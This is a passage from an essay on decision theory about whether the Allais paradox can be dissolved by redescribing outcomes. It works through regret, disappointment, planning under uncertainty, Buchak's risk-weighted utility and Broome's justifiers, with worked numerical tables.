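The sure-thing principle links the two choices only if 1B and 2B have the same outcomes on balls 1 to 11. After the split they don't, so the principle no longer requires the same letter in both choices. Baccelli and Mongin describe it as holding "vacuously": the choices comply with it because it doesn't apply to them. (The obvious worry is that a theorist could excuse any choice this way.)

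Someone who chooses 2B can also have reason for regret. If ball 11 comes up, 2A would have paid 100 million, just as 1A would have in the first choice. One of Yudkowsky's readers noticed this after working through the dollar version for half an hour. The reader had been comfortable with 2B because they thought they would probably have lost anyway, but that comfort "evaporated" once they imagined knowing which chance had decided the loss.

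The redescription depends on what the loser finds out. Suppose she learns her prize but not the number on the ball. After losing on 1B, she can work out that it was ball 11. After losing on 2B, she knows only that it was one of 90 balls, and 2A would have paid on just one of them. Even this difference may not be enough to justify the redescription. If her regret is proportional to the probability that she gave up a prize, she feels one ninetieth as much regret under 2B but is ninety times as likely to feel it, so the expected regret is the same. For "0 without regret" to be accurate, she has to more or less ignore a one-in-ninety chance that she gave up a prize.

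The table is also incomplete, as Baccelli and Mongin point out. If one of balls 1 to 10 is drawn, someone who chose 1A or 2A gets 100 million when she could have had 500 million. If the theorist counts regret, she has to count it there too, and it counts against the A options.

### Regret on every ball

Minimax regret is a simple way to count all the regret. For each option and each ball, we take the difference in utility between the best prize available for that ball and the prize the option gives. We then pick the option whose largest difference is smallest.

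Let 0, 100 and 500 million have utilities of 0, 10 and 11. These values are invented to make the arithmetic easy. They give 1A and 1B equal expected utilities, and likewise 2A and 2B, so regret alone decides. In the first choice, the worst regret under A is 1, on balls 1 to 10, and the worst under B is 10, on ball 11, so the rule selects 1A, as Allais wanted. But the regrets in the second choice are the same, so the rule also selects 2A.

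Unlike minimax regret, more refined theories take probabilities into account. In one that the decision theorist David Bell proposed in 1982, each outcome has a value of its own, regret reduces it, and the person maximizes the expected total. This theory doesn't produce Allais's choices either. Let *a* be the regret of getting 100 million when 500 million was available, and *b* the regret of getting nothing when 100 million was available. In both choices, A has an expected regret of 0.10*a* and B has an expected regret of 0.01*b*. If strong regret about getting nothing moves a person from B to A in one choice, it therefore does so in the other too.

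In the same year, the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a regret theory that can produce Allais's choices. According to Baccelli and Mongin, it succeeds because it assumes that the two options in a choice depend on independent draws, as if each had its own urn. A simplified calculation shows why independence matters. If the utilities are still 0, 10 and 11, and regret grows faster than the gap that causes it, say as a tenth of the gap squared, then gaps of 1, 10 and 11 cause regrets of 0.1, 10 and 12.1.

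| Expected regret | One ball for both options | A separate ball for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1B | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2A | 0.01 | 1.08 |
| 2B | 0.10 | 0.99 |

With separate urns, someone who chose 2A can win nothing while the other urn pays 500 million. This happens 8.9% of the time and causes a regret of 12.1. If one ball decides both gambles, it can't happen, because 2A pays whenever 2B does. The extra regret makes 2B slightly better than 2A, while 1A remains better than 1B. More generally, separate urns make 2A less attractive relative to 2B whenever the regret over the largest gap exceeds the sum of the regrets over the two smaller gaps.

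This solution gives up another axiom, transitivity. The person in the example prefers 2A to 2B if one ball settles both, and prefers 2B to 2A if each has its own ball. But she would be indifferent between 2A settled by 2B's ball and 2A settled by a ball of its own, since both have the same prizes, probabilities and expected regret. Together, these three attitudes violate transitivity. They don't violate the sure-thing principle, because her comparisons still ignore every state in which the two options pay the same, although Baccelli and Mongin attribute the result to a failure of that principle.

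Separate urns are also a different problem from the 100-ball table, where one ball determines the result of both options. Allais's choices need another explanation when people make them while looking at that table.

### Disappointment

A person who feels regret compares her prize with what another option would have paid, while a person who feels disappointment compares it with what her own option might have paid if a different ball had been drawn. Bell also proposed a theory of disappointment. In the simplified version that Baccelli and Mongin use, a person is disappointed when her prize is below her option's average prize, and she feels worse the bigger the shortfall.

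The average prizes are 100 million for 1A, 139 million for 1B, 11 million for 2A and 50 million for 2B. Winning nothing therefore falls 139 million short of the average under 1B but only 50 million short under 2B. The size of the shortfall looks like a graded version of the distinction between "0 with disappointment" and "0 without disappointment".

Baccelli and Mongin say that the theory easily gives Allais's choices if the person looks only at the worst case for each option. That rule gives 1A but not 2B, because the worst case under 2A is winning nothing with a shortfall of 11 million, which is milder than 2B's worst case of winning nothing with a shortfall of 50 million.

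Taking averages works better. Suppose the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 million are 0, 50 and 100, and each disappointment costs the square root of the shortfall in millions:

| | Expected utility without disappointment | Expected utility with disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 50 | 50 |
| 1B | 54.5 | 48.8 |
| 2A | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 2B | 10 | 3.6 |

Without disappointment, this person picks B both times. With disappointment, she picks 1A and 2B, so the theory can produce Allais's choices. But if disappointment grows with the square of the shortfall instead of the square root, no assignment of utilities to the three prizes produces those choices.

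It also works for a different reason from the one the redescription suggests. Disappointment lowers the value of 1B by about 5.7 units in this example, and ball 11 accounts for only 0.1 of them. Nearly all the rest comes from balls 12 to 100, where the person wins 100 million francs but feels let down because the average was 139 million. Some people might react like this, but readers of the paradox usually have in mind the pain of coming away with nothing.

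### Does the dilemma hold?

Baccelli and Mongin argue that, once the feeling is properly developed, each of these theories can keep the sure-thing principle or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both. Regret with a shared ball keeps the principle but doesn't reproduce the choices. Disappointment reproduces them but violates the principle, because how good a prize is on one ball depends on what the option pays on the others.

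For regret, and as long as one ball settles both options, the dilemma seems right. Working out the theory shows that the intuitive contrast between "0 with regret" and "0 without regret" was a mistake about where regret occurs. (A person who sees only her prize and ignores small suspicions is an exception, but her regret depends on what could have happened on other balls, so it behaves more like disappointment.)

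Whether disappointment theory violates the sure-thing principle depends on what the outcomes are. If they are sums of money, it does, as Baccelli and Mongin say. But anyone who redescribes the outcomes has already denied that they are just sums of money. Every entry in the last column of the table above is an ordinary expected utility over outcomes such as "100 million, with a shortfall of 39 million". On balls 12 to 100, 1B has that outcome and 1A doesn't, so the two options have no outcome in common and the principle doesn't apply to them. Disappointment theory can therefore reproduce Allais's choices and still satisfy the principle, though again only vacuously.

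This would not satisfy Baccelli and Mongin, who think a successful redescription should make the principle *require* the second choice, given the first, and not merely permit it. They compare a vacuous defence to that of a scientist who dismisses a failed test by saying the conditions weren't right. She may be correct, but she hasn't explained the result. Their standard is high, since a case that an axiom doesn't cover can't refute it. But they are right that the axiom adds nothing to the explanation here, which comes entirely from the assumption about how disappointment grows. A theorist could make that assumption without accepting the sure-thing principle.

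These richer outcomes also bring back the problem of lemonade in hot weather on a cold day. A gamble whose average prize is 11 million can't include the outcome "0, with a shortfall of 139 million", so it would be hard to test the principle on these outcomes.

Moreover, some people who choose 1A and 2B may expect to take a loss on 1B as calmly as a loss on 2B. They can still accept Allais's second reason, which was about how the chances in a gamble fit together. The theorist then has no feeling to add to the table, so their choices can satisfy the sure-thing principle only if the two zeros differ in some other way.

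## Does a chooser's attitude to risk change what actually happens?

Even if someone who picks 1A and 2B has no feelings to add to her outcomes, risk might still affect what happens in other ways. Waiting to hear about an uncertain prize makes it harder to plan, and tossing a coin for a prize gives the loser a chance he wouldn't otherwise have had. If we rule out such effects too, a cautious chooser differs from a bold one only in how she weighs the gamble, and it is much less clear that this belongs in a description of what happens.

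### Planning around an uncertain prize

A person who is certain to receive $24,000 in five years can borrow about $17,900 today at 6% and repay the loan out of the prize. If she has only a 34% chance of the prize, she can't safely borrow against it, because she will probably have to repay the loan without it. Yudkowsky made this point in a comment under *Allais Malaise* (he used $18,000, which would leave her $88 short) and called it by far the strongest argument he could think of for treating Allais's choices as rational.

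In his dollar version of the problem, 1A is the certain $24,000. Suppose all the prizes arrive in five years and the person can borrow only against a certain prize. If every dollar is worth the same to her, she should choose 1A as long as having the money early is worth more to her than the extra $2,206 that 1B pays on average. In the second choice she can't borrow under either option, so she should choose 2B for its higher average. These are Allais's choices, and she makes them while maximizing expected utility, without her feelings playing any part.

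The forum user kilobug made the same argument without loans in *Is risk aversion really irrational?* (2012). Until a gamble resolves, the person taking it knows less about her future than if she had chosen the safe option, and she may have to make other decisions in the meantime. In a follow-up, *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information*, kilobug turned this into an objection to independence. He would rather have a trip to Ecuador than a laptop, and a laptop than a trip to Iceland. Independence therefore requires him to prefer a coin toss between Ecuador and the laptop to one between Ecuador and Iceland. But with the second toss he knows before the result that he is going somewhere, so he can book time off work, buy a backpack and apply for a passport.

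The following utilities are invented, but they fit his story:

| | Prepares for a trip | Doesn't prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | 10 | 6 |
| Laptop | 4 | 7 |
| Iceland | 6 | 2 |

If he learns his prize straight away, he prepares for either trip but not for the laptop, so Ecuador is worth 10 to him, the laptop 7 and Iceland 6. Now suppose he must decide whether to prepare before he knows the result of the toss. If the toss is between Ecuador and the laptop, preparing gives him an average of 7 and not preparing gives him 6.5. If it is between Ecuador and Iceland, preparing gives him an average of 8. He should therefore prefer the toss that includes Iceland, even though he likes Iceland less than the laptop.

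Ignorance costs him nothing in the Ecuador–Iceland toss, because the same preparation is best whichever trip he wins. In the other toss it costs him 1.5, the difference between 7 and the 8.5 he would average if he knew the result before deciding. More generally, write *V* for the value of a prospect when the person makes the best plan she can. For any two prospects X and Y,

*V*(even chance of X or Y) ≤ ½ *V*(X) + ½ *V*(Y),

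and the two sides are equal only if a single plan is best for both. Independence needs them to be equal every time.

This disadvantage can also change which gamble an agent should take. In kilobug's other example, an agent has nine paperclips, and its utility is the square root of the number it ends up with. It can accept seven more or toss a coin for eighteen more. It can also give up nine for a 20% chance of winning a hundred. It should take this second bet if it wins the toss and decline if it loses, but if it has to decide before the coin lands, it must give one answer for both cases.

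| | Toss resolved before the second bet | Toss resolved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the seven, then take the second bet | 4.19 | 4.19 |
| Toss the coin, then respond as well as possible | 4.28 | 4.10 |

So an agent that knows the second bet is coming should toss the coin if the result will arrive in time, and otherwise take the seven.

Yudkowsky didn't remember anyone making this point before, but economists had been discussing it since about 1970. Jan Mossin described the problem in 1969, and *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions* (Spence and Zeckhauser, 1972) analysed people who must decide how much to spend before they know how much they will have. According to *The Cost of Delayed Lottery Resolution* (Bordley, 1988), this work showed that such a person's utility for a lottery won't equal the expected utility of its consequences. Bordley derived a formula for small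 gambles and found that it agreed with many of Kahneman and Tversky's observations. *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) gave axioms for people who distinguish lotteries by when they resolve. The theory keeps the independence axiom for lotteries that resolve on the same date.

Several of kilobug's readers replied that independence still holds because the outcomes are whole histories, and "a laptop" is a different history from "a laptop, a useless backpack and a week's wasted leave". kilobug answered that anyone can rescue the axioms by splitting events finely enough, but that the axioms are then unnecessary. But independence still constrains choices in his own example. Once the table has six entries, it requires anyone facing the Ecuador–Iceland toss to prepare, since preparing is better whichever trip comes up. Others can also check the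 difference between these outcomes without relying on the chooser's word, because the backpack is a physical object.

Planning can't explain every cautious choice, though. One reader pointed out that a person might buy a lottery ticket and learn the result within seconds, with nothing to plan in between. If Allais's prizes are also paid immediately, someone who still chooses 1A and 2B needs a defence that doesn't rely on planning.

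### The mother's coin toss

Another reader gave the example of someone who likes soup and steak equally but prefers either of them to a random choice between the two, because then she knows whether to fetch a spoon or a knife. The preference goes the other way in a case the economist Mark Machina published in 1989. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either.

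This violates independence. If giving the treat to Abigail is exactly as good as giving it to Benjamin, then replacing Abigail with Benjamin half the time should make no difference, so the toss should be as good as giving the treat to Abigail. If each outcome is worth 10, the toss is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10, and the average of two numbers can't be higher than both of them. Planning can't account for her preference for the toss either, because it can only make a mixture worth less than the average of its parts.

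Peter Diamond, another economist, had used the same structure in 1967 against John Harsanyi, who wanted to apply expected-utility theory to choices on behalf of a whole society. In terms of the treat, his comparison looks like this:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abigail | Abigail has it | Abigail has it |
| Toss for it | Abigail has it | Benjamin has it |

The two policies have the same outcome if the coin lands heads, so under the sure-thing principle we should ignore that column. In the tails column, one child has the treat under either policy, and by assumption it doesn't matter which child. The principle therefore implies that the policies are equally good. Diamond thought tossing was better because it gives Benjamin a fair chance.

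The usual redescription makes the chance part of the outcome. Suppose a child getting the treat is worth 12 if they won it in a fair toss and 10 if their mother decided. The toss is now worth 12, and giving the treat to Abigail is worth 10. The heads column no longer contains the same outcome twice, so the sure-thing principle doesn't apply to it.

In Machina's extension of the example, the coin favours Abigail, but Benjamin argues that their mother should toss again because she has just said she would rather toss a coin than give Abigail the treat. If the outcomes are only "Abigail has it" and "Benjamin has it", she seems to face the same choice as before the toss, and she will keep tossing no matter who wins. Machina has the mother reply that Benjamin has had his chance.

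The finer outcomes explain why the mother stops after one toss. Giving Abigail the treat is now worth 12, because Abigail has won it. A second toss might give it to Benjamin after his sister had already won it fairly, which is worse than never having tossed. If that is worth 6, the second toss averages 9, so the mother hands over the treat. Machina himself preferred to keep the outcomes simple and change the theory. He argued that a risk someone has already run can still affect what she should prefer afterwards. On both accounts the mother considers the first toss, but Machina makes it part of the rule for choosing rather than part of the outcome.

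The children end up with the same things whether or not their mother tosses the coin, but the histories differ, because with a toss Benjamin could have won. People care about such differences in other settings too. A commenter on kilobug's second post listed three ways to end up with $100 and ranked them in this order: earning it, receiving it as a gift, and stealing it from someone who will never miss it. Another doubted that anyone has preferences about the past, and suggested that the first commenter only cared about what he and others would remember. The first replied that this only shows he could be fooled, and that being fooled isn't the same as getting what he wanted.

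We can test the mother in the same way. Suppose she discovers that evening that the coin had two heads. If she wanted Benjamin to have a chance, she has failed and should make it up to him. If she only wanted both children to feel that she had treated them fairly, she can throw the coin away and say nothing. Either preference is coherent, and in both cases she had to toss the coin, because her wish for fairness alone didn't make the toss happen.

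### Risk as part of the outcome

Suppose someone still prefers 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A when there are no delays, no coins tossed for fairness, and no feelings about the result. Could anything else distinguish her outcomes?

The philosopher Paul Weirich answered in 1986 that the risk itself could change what happens. A person who takes 1B has exposed herself to a 1% chance of getting nothing, whichever ball comes up. If she is averse to risk for its own sake, every outcome of 1B is a little worse for her than the same prize without the gamble. In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, Schwarz describes getting $1,000 from a risky gamble and getting a sure $1,000 as different outcomes.

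If the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 million francs are 0, 1 and 2 before we account for risk, the expected utilities of the four options are 1 for 1A, 1.09 for 1B, 0.11 for 2A and 0.20 for 2B. To produce Allais's choices of 1A over 1B and 2B over 2A, we must subtract more than 0.09 from 1B for risk, and the amount we subtract from 2B must exceed the amount we subtract from 2A by less than 0.09.

Whether this works depends on how we measure risk. If the penalty for risk is 0.3 times the standard deviation of the utilities, 1B falls to 0.994 and ranks below 1A, while 2B falls to 0.020 and still ranks above 2A at 0.016. A penalty proportional to the variance can't produce both rankings, because 2B's variance exceeds 2A's by 0.26, while 1B's exceeds 1A's by only 0.10. Any such penalty large enough to make someone choose 1A over 1B will also make her choose 2A over 2B. So a dislike of risk isn't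 enough to explain the choice of 1A and 2B, because some ways of disliking risk lead to different choices.

If the probabilities are objective, the risk a chooser runs is a fact that depends on what is in the urn and which option she picks, and it would exist even if she never thought about it. Suppose two people, one who hates risk and one who is indifferent to it, both take 1B and draw ball 50. Both ran a 1% risk of getting nothing, and both now have 100 million. Nothing outside their heads distinguishes the two histories. The cautious person's attitude affects how good her history is by her own standards, but not what happens in it.

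The answer is less clear if the probabilities are only her degrees of belief, because the risk is then a fact about her state of mind. One commenter on *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information* argued that von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework excludes such facts from outcomes, so that their agents are in effect "Cartesian dualists", with minds outside the world they choose for. Another asked why her own mental states can't be part of the outcome if those of the people she loves can. The second commenter seems right, since nothing in the theorem rules out outcomes that include mental states. But including them raises the same difficulty that lemonade did for Savage, because nobody can offer "100 million, after running a risk of getting nothing" for certain.

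### What might have been

The philosophers Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley argued, in work published between 2015 and 2019, that how desirable an outcome is can depend on what would or could have happened instead. On their view, getting nothing is worse when you could easily have had a fortune than when you never had much hope. This resembles regret, but the person doesn't have to feel anything. She might think the first situation is worse even if she will never find out that she was in it.

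Unlike Weirich's theory, this one doesn't lower the utility of every prize to account for the risk. In Allais's problem, only the outcome for ball 11 needs a different utility. With the same utilities as before, 1B is 0.09 better than 1A, and ball 11 comes up 1% of the time. Getting nothing after passing up a certain fortune must therefore be more than 9 worse than merely getting nothing. That penalty is over nine times the value of the fortune, which is hard to take seriously. But if 500 million is worth only 1.11 to her instead of 2, 1B is just 0.001 better, and a penalty just over 0.1 is enough. As with feelings, the explanation is most believable when the choice was close before the penalty was counted.

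The theorist also has to choose the right fact about what might have happened. It must be that the loser could have *made sure* of 100 million in the first choice but not in the second. It can't be that she would have won 100 million with A, because, as with regret, that is true of ball 11 in both choices.

Here the two outcomes contain the same actual events. She has no money, and she feels no worse about it in one case than in the other. The outcomes differ in which options were open to her. That difference doesn't depend on her attitude, and anyone can check it by reading the terms of the gamble, though some philosophers are reluctant to count such facts as part of the world. The same account fits Machina's mother fairly well. After Abigail has won, Benjamin's chance is something that might have been, and his mother still values his having had it. In their 2015 paper, Stefánsson and Bradley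 defended this sort of preference, arguing that a rational person can care about the chance of an event even when she knows whether the event occurred.

### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) leaves the outcomes alone and changes the rule for combining them. She thinks utilities and probabilities don't settle how someone should choose. A person also has to decide how much weight to give the worse possibilities compared with the better ones, and reasonable people can decide this differently.

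Suppose a gamble has three prizes, which we list from worst to best as x₁, x₂ and x₃, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

*u*(x₁) + *r*(*p*₂ + *p*₃) × [*u*(x₂) − *u*(x₁)] + *r*(*p*₃) × [*u*(x₃) − *u*(x₂)].

The person starts with the utility of the worst prize, since she is sure of at least that much. She then adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by a function *r* of her chance of doing at least that well. The function never falls as the chance rises, and *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², she is cautious, because she gives improvements she might not get less weight than their probability.

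For 1B, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 again, the cautious version gives 0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, which is less than the 1 she gets from 1A. The full results are:

| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, with *r*(*p*) = *p*² |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 | 1 |
| 1B | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| 2A | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| 2B | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

An expected utility maximizer here picks 1B and 2B, while Buchak's cautious chooser picks 1A and 2B, because an extra percentage point of probability matters more to her near certainty. Raising her chance of 100 million from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds 0.0021. This captures Allais's second reason, that the chances in a gamble can't be valued one at a time.

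On this account the outcomes are just the prizes, with no extra fact, so 100 million is worth 1 whether it came from 1A or 1B. Her caution is a way of choosing between gambles, and changing her *r* would change nothing in the world except, perhaps, which gamble she picks. The theory therefore violates the sure-thing principle outright, because the shared prize on balls 12 to 100 affects which option she prefers.

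### Translating Buchak back into expected utility

According to Schwarz, Richard Pettigrew showed in 2015 how to restate Buchak's theory using the ordinary expected-utility rule and a restricted utility function. One way is to label every prize with the gamble it came from and adjust its utility. In 1B, the formula gives 100 million a total weight of 0.99² − 0.10² = 0.9701, although its probability is 0.89. If we multiply its utility by 0.9701/0.89, or 1.09, we can use the real probability instead. The same adjustment works for the other prizes, and the average is still 0.9901.

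However, it isn't the only adjustment that gives this average. We could also charge every prize from 1B the same 0.0999, which is more like Weirich's approach:

| Prize from 1B | Probability | Original utility | Utility after reweighting | Utility after a flat charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 100 million | 0.89 | 1 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 500 million | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.90 |
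| Average | | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If we do the same for the other three options, both translations rank all four exactly as Buchak's formula does, but they value the prizes very differently. In the reweighted column, winning 500 million from 1B is much worse than winning 100 million from it. No actual winner would swap the larger prize for the smaller one, and neither would Buchak's chooser, because once the draw is over she values the larger at 2 and the smaller at 1. The reweighted numbers are best read as only a way to reproduce her ranking of gambles. The flat charge puts the prizes in a sensible order, so it could describe someone who minds having taken the risk.

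The label is true, since the money did come from 1B, but it is just as true for a chooser who ignores risk. The adjusted utilities were also calculated from *r*. So the existence of the translation doesn't show that Buchak's chooser cares about some fact that her original description left out.

Schwarz thinks the wider disagreement over redescription is largely verbal. Economists usually want a utility function over material goods so that they can predict what people buy, while philosophers want one that represents everything a person ultimately cares about. He says that if he wanted a predictive model, he would try to keep the expected-utility rule and restrict the utility function, as Pettigrew did. Whether we do this or change the rule, we can predict the same choices among the four gambles, but our decision affects what we think the chooser wants, which we can't determine from her choices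 alone.

### Who wants to hear the news early?

Choices about information can at least distinguish people who are planning from people who weigh chances unusually. A planner who maximizes expected utility never loses by receiving a free hint before she acts, because she can ignore it. So she never has a reason to prefer learning everything at the end to learning some of it earlier.

People who make Allais's choices may well prefer to learn a gamble's outcome all at once rather than in stages. The economist David Dillenberger studied agents who don't maximize expected utility and who evaluate multi-stage gambles by working back from the last stage. He proved that such an agent always prefers the uncertainty to resolve all at once if and only if her preferences over one-stage gambles have a property associated with Allais-type choices.

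People can also have emotional reasons to care about when they learn an outcome. Someone who puts off opening a letter that would help her plan may be enjoying the hope that it contains good news. To remove the planning motive, Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) used lotteries over how participants would spend their time, working at a task or watching YouTube videos, instead of lotteries over money. Someone who learns early that she will receive money can change her spending, but she can't change a fixed stretch of work or video. A participant who wants to know sooner must therefore have some other reason, which could be curiosity or dread as easily as a rule for weighing chances.

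## If any outcome can be redescribed, what does the theory still forbid?

Theorists have distinguished outcomes in Allais's problem by certainty, regret, disappointment, risk and what might have been. Some of these distinctions are easier to defend than others. But if a theorist may draw a new one whenever a choice seems to violate an axiom, no choice will ever violate one, and the axioms can't separate sensible choices from foolish ones. This emptiness objection threatens even transitivity, which most people find obvious and which applies even to choices without risk.

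### Maurice's holidays

The philosopher John Broome raised the objection in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and again in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). His example is a man called Maurice, who would stay at home rather than visit Rome, visit Rome rather than go mountaineering, and go mountaineering rather than stay at home.

No utilities fit these preferences, because home would need a higher number than Rome, Rome a higher number than mountaineering, and mountaineering a higher number than home. But Maurice has reasons for them, which *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) explains. Cities bore him, so he prefers home to Rome. Mountains frighten him, but he thinks staying home to avoid them would be cowardly. He doesn't mind choosing Rome over the mountains, because that makes him look cultured.

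If he cares about being a coward, then an evening at home after turning down Rome and an evening at home after turning down the mountains are different outcomes for him. Once we split them, it is easy to find utilities that work:

| Maurice's options | What he takes | What he turns down |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home, with nothing cowardly about it: 3 | Rome: 2 |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome: 2 | Mountaineering: 1 |
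| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering: 1 | Home, as a coward: 0 |

The same thing can happen whenever a consideration matters in some pairings and not in others. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) retells the economist Amartya Sen's example of a guest who takes one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for her host. She takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the two apples, she takes the small one to be polite.

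### Cake and tea

Sen's best-known examples concern the contraction property, a condition more basic than transitivity. If someone picks an item from a menu, she should still pick it when we remove some of the other items. Anyone who always picks the top item on a single fixed ranking satisfies this condition, since removing lower-ranked items leaves the same item on top.

In one example, a guest chooses first from a plate of cake. She takes the medium piece when there is a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small piece when there are only the small and the medium. Removing a piece she wasn't going to eat has changed her choice.

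In the other, an acquaintance invites someone to his home for tea, and she accepts. If he had offered her a choice of tea or cocaine, she would have stayed away. Adding an option she doesn't want has changed her choice between having tea and staying away.

The menu matters for a different reason in each case. The guest follows a rule of never taking the largest piece, and she needs to see the menu to know which piece that is. The person invited to tea learns something about her host from what he offers, and would presumably also stay away if a friend had told her about the cocaine.

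We can redescribe both cases so that neither person violates the contraction property. The guest takes "the second-largest piece" each time, and tea with someone who offers only tea is a different outcome from tea with someone who also offers cocaine. Both redescriptions seem reasonable.

### A recipe for any pattern of choice

But the method also works when the redescription isn't reasonable. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and we know nothing else about her. Whatever A, B and C are, we can split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". She now prefers A-with-B to B, B to C, and C to A-with-C, so the cycle is gone.

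We can describe any pattern of choice as maximizing utility if we label each item with the whole menu it comes from. "Medium piece, from a plate of three" and "medium piece, from a plate of two" become two items. If the person chooses differently from the same menu on different days, we add the date. Each labelled item then appears on only one menu, so we can assign a utility of 1 to the item she takes from each menu and 0 to everything else on it without ever giving one item two utilities.

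The same method works for gambles. We label every prize with its gamble and the menu that gamble came from, then assign a utility of 1 to every prize in the chosen gamble and 0 to every prize in the others. Whatever the probabilities, the chosen gamble then has an expected utility of 1 and the others have 0. This makes Allais's choices of 1A and 2B consistent with the theory. It also makes 1B and 2A consistent, though hardly anyone defends that pair.

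The recipe works because axioms like transitivity only constrain preferences that share an outcome. If someone prefers home to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, transitivity requires them to prefer home to mountaineering, because Rome appears in both preferences. If we count Rome when the alternative is home and Rome when the alternative is mountaineering as different outcomes, the two preferences no longer share one, so transitivity doesn't apply.

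Filipović shows how little the recipe rules out with the example of Herb, an investor choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen. Herb wants only a high return, but he hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, or Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault. Fiat seems a fine choice to him when the alternative is Renault. So he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. These preferences seem to form a cycle, but we can excuse Herb just as we excused Maurice, by counting buying Fiat over Renault and buying Fiat over Volkswagen as different outcomes.

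Decision theorists had worried about this since at least the 1960s, as Baccelli and Mongin document. In 1968 Howard Raiffa set out the regret defence of Allais's choices, without endorsing it, and complained that under this defence "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that without constraints "the consequences can always be interpreted so as to satisfy the axioms". The theory would then be empty both as a description of what people do and as advice about what they should do. In 1979 Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson wrote that another of Savage's axioms would become a tautology if theorists redefined the consequences after every apparent violation. They wanted a balance between redefining the consequences and letting a violation stand.

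### Broome's justifiers

Broome treats two versions of an outcome as different outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. Alternatively, the theorist can distinguish outcomes as finely as she likes, but rationality requires people to be indifferent between any two that don't differ in a justifier.

Broome thinks these are equivalent, and Herb's case shows why. If having Volkswagen as the alternative isn't a justifier, Herb is irrational whether we count one Fiat outcome or two. If there is only one, his preferences form a cycle. If there are two, rationality requires him to be indifferent between them, but he ranks one above Renault and the other below Volkswagen.

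Whether Maurice's preferences are rational depends on whether it really is cowardly to stay at home after turning down the mountains. If it is, Broome would say that the cowardice makes the evening worse, which gives Maurice a justifier for treating it as a different outcome from staying at home without having turned them down. Otherwise the two outcomes are the same, and his preferences are irrational.

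This requires someone to decide which differences are justifiers, and Filipović argues that we can't always do so without assuming the answer. In his example, Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains if he stayed at home, and would feel silly doing so after turning down the real ones. To know whether feeling silly is a justifier, we have to know whether it makes his evening worse, and it is hard to see how to settle that without first deciding whether it is reasonable for Maurice to mind. If feeling silly does count, it is unclear why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat doesn't, since that is also an unpleasant feeling caused by the alternative.

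One could answer that a feeling is something that happens to Maurice, so an evening spent feeling silly is different from a comfortable one. A more serious objection, made by the philosopher James Dreier in 1996, is that Broome's rule depends on what could justify a set of preferences, even if that has nothing to do with why the person has them. Suppose another man has Maurice's three preferences but has never thought about courage. Broome's rule still counts his preferences as consistent, because his two evenings at home differ in a justifier. But he may simply be muddled, since courage has nothing to do with why he has those preferences.

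Baccelli and Mongin accept this objection and add that "rational" is ambiguous in Broome's rule. It could mean that the guest's choice of cake fits her wish to be polite, or that politeness was worth wishing for in that situation. Decision theorists have mostly asked only whether choices fit together, but Broome's rule seems to require judging whether the wishes behind them are worth having as well.

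### Preferences that nobody can act on

Broome was happy with that result, since he wanted to show that rationality can't be only a matter of fit. He was arguing against a view that goes back to David Hume, who wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Broome calls people who think any preferences can be rational extreme Humeans. Moderate Humeans agree that no single preference is irrational, but think that some combinations are. They think it is irrational, for example, to have intransitive preferences, or to prefer a means that leads to a worse result when you have no other reason to favour it. Most people who accept the axioms of expected-utility theory as the whole of practical rationality are moderate Humeans.

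Broome argues that the moderate position collapses. After the split, Maurice has four outcomes to rank, which makes six pairs. He could face a choice between the outcomes in only three of them:

| Pair | Could he face this choice? |
|---|---|
| Home after turning down Rome, or Rome | Yes |
| Rome, or mountaineering | Yes |
| Mountaineering, or home after turning down mountaineering | Yes |
| Home after turning down Rome, or mountaineering | No |
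| Rome, or home after turning down mountaineering | No |
| Home after turning down Rome, or home after turning down mountaineering | No |

For instance, nobody can offer Maurice a choice between mountaineering and home-after-turning-down-Rome, because if he stayed at home he would be turning down mountaineering. Broome calls preferences that could guide a choice practical. The others are non-practical, but the axioms apply to them too. Since Maurice prefers home-after-turning-down-Rome to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, transitivity commits him to preferring home-after-turning-down-Rome to mountaineering.

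His three practical preferences can conflict only with his non-practical ones, not with each other, and he can always avoid a conflict by having non-practical preferences that fit. We could rule this out by requiring him to be indifferent between the two evenings at home. But a moderate Humean can't accept that requirement, because it would forbid a single preference on its own. So she has to allow any pattern of practical preferences. Broome concludes that she "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

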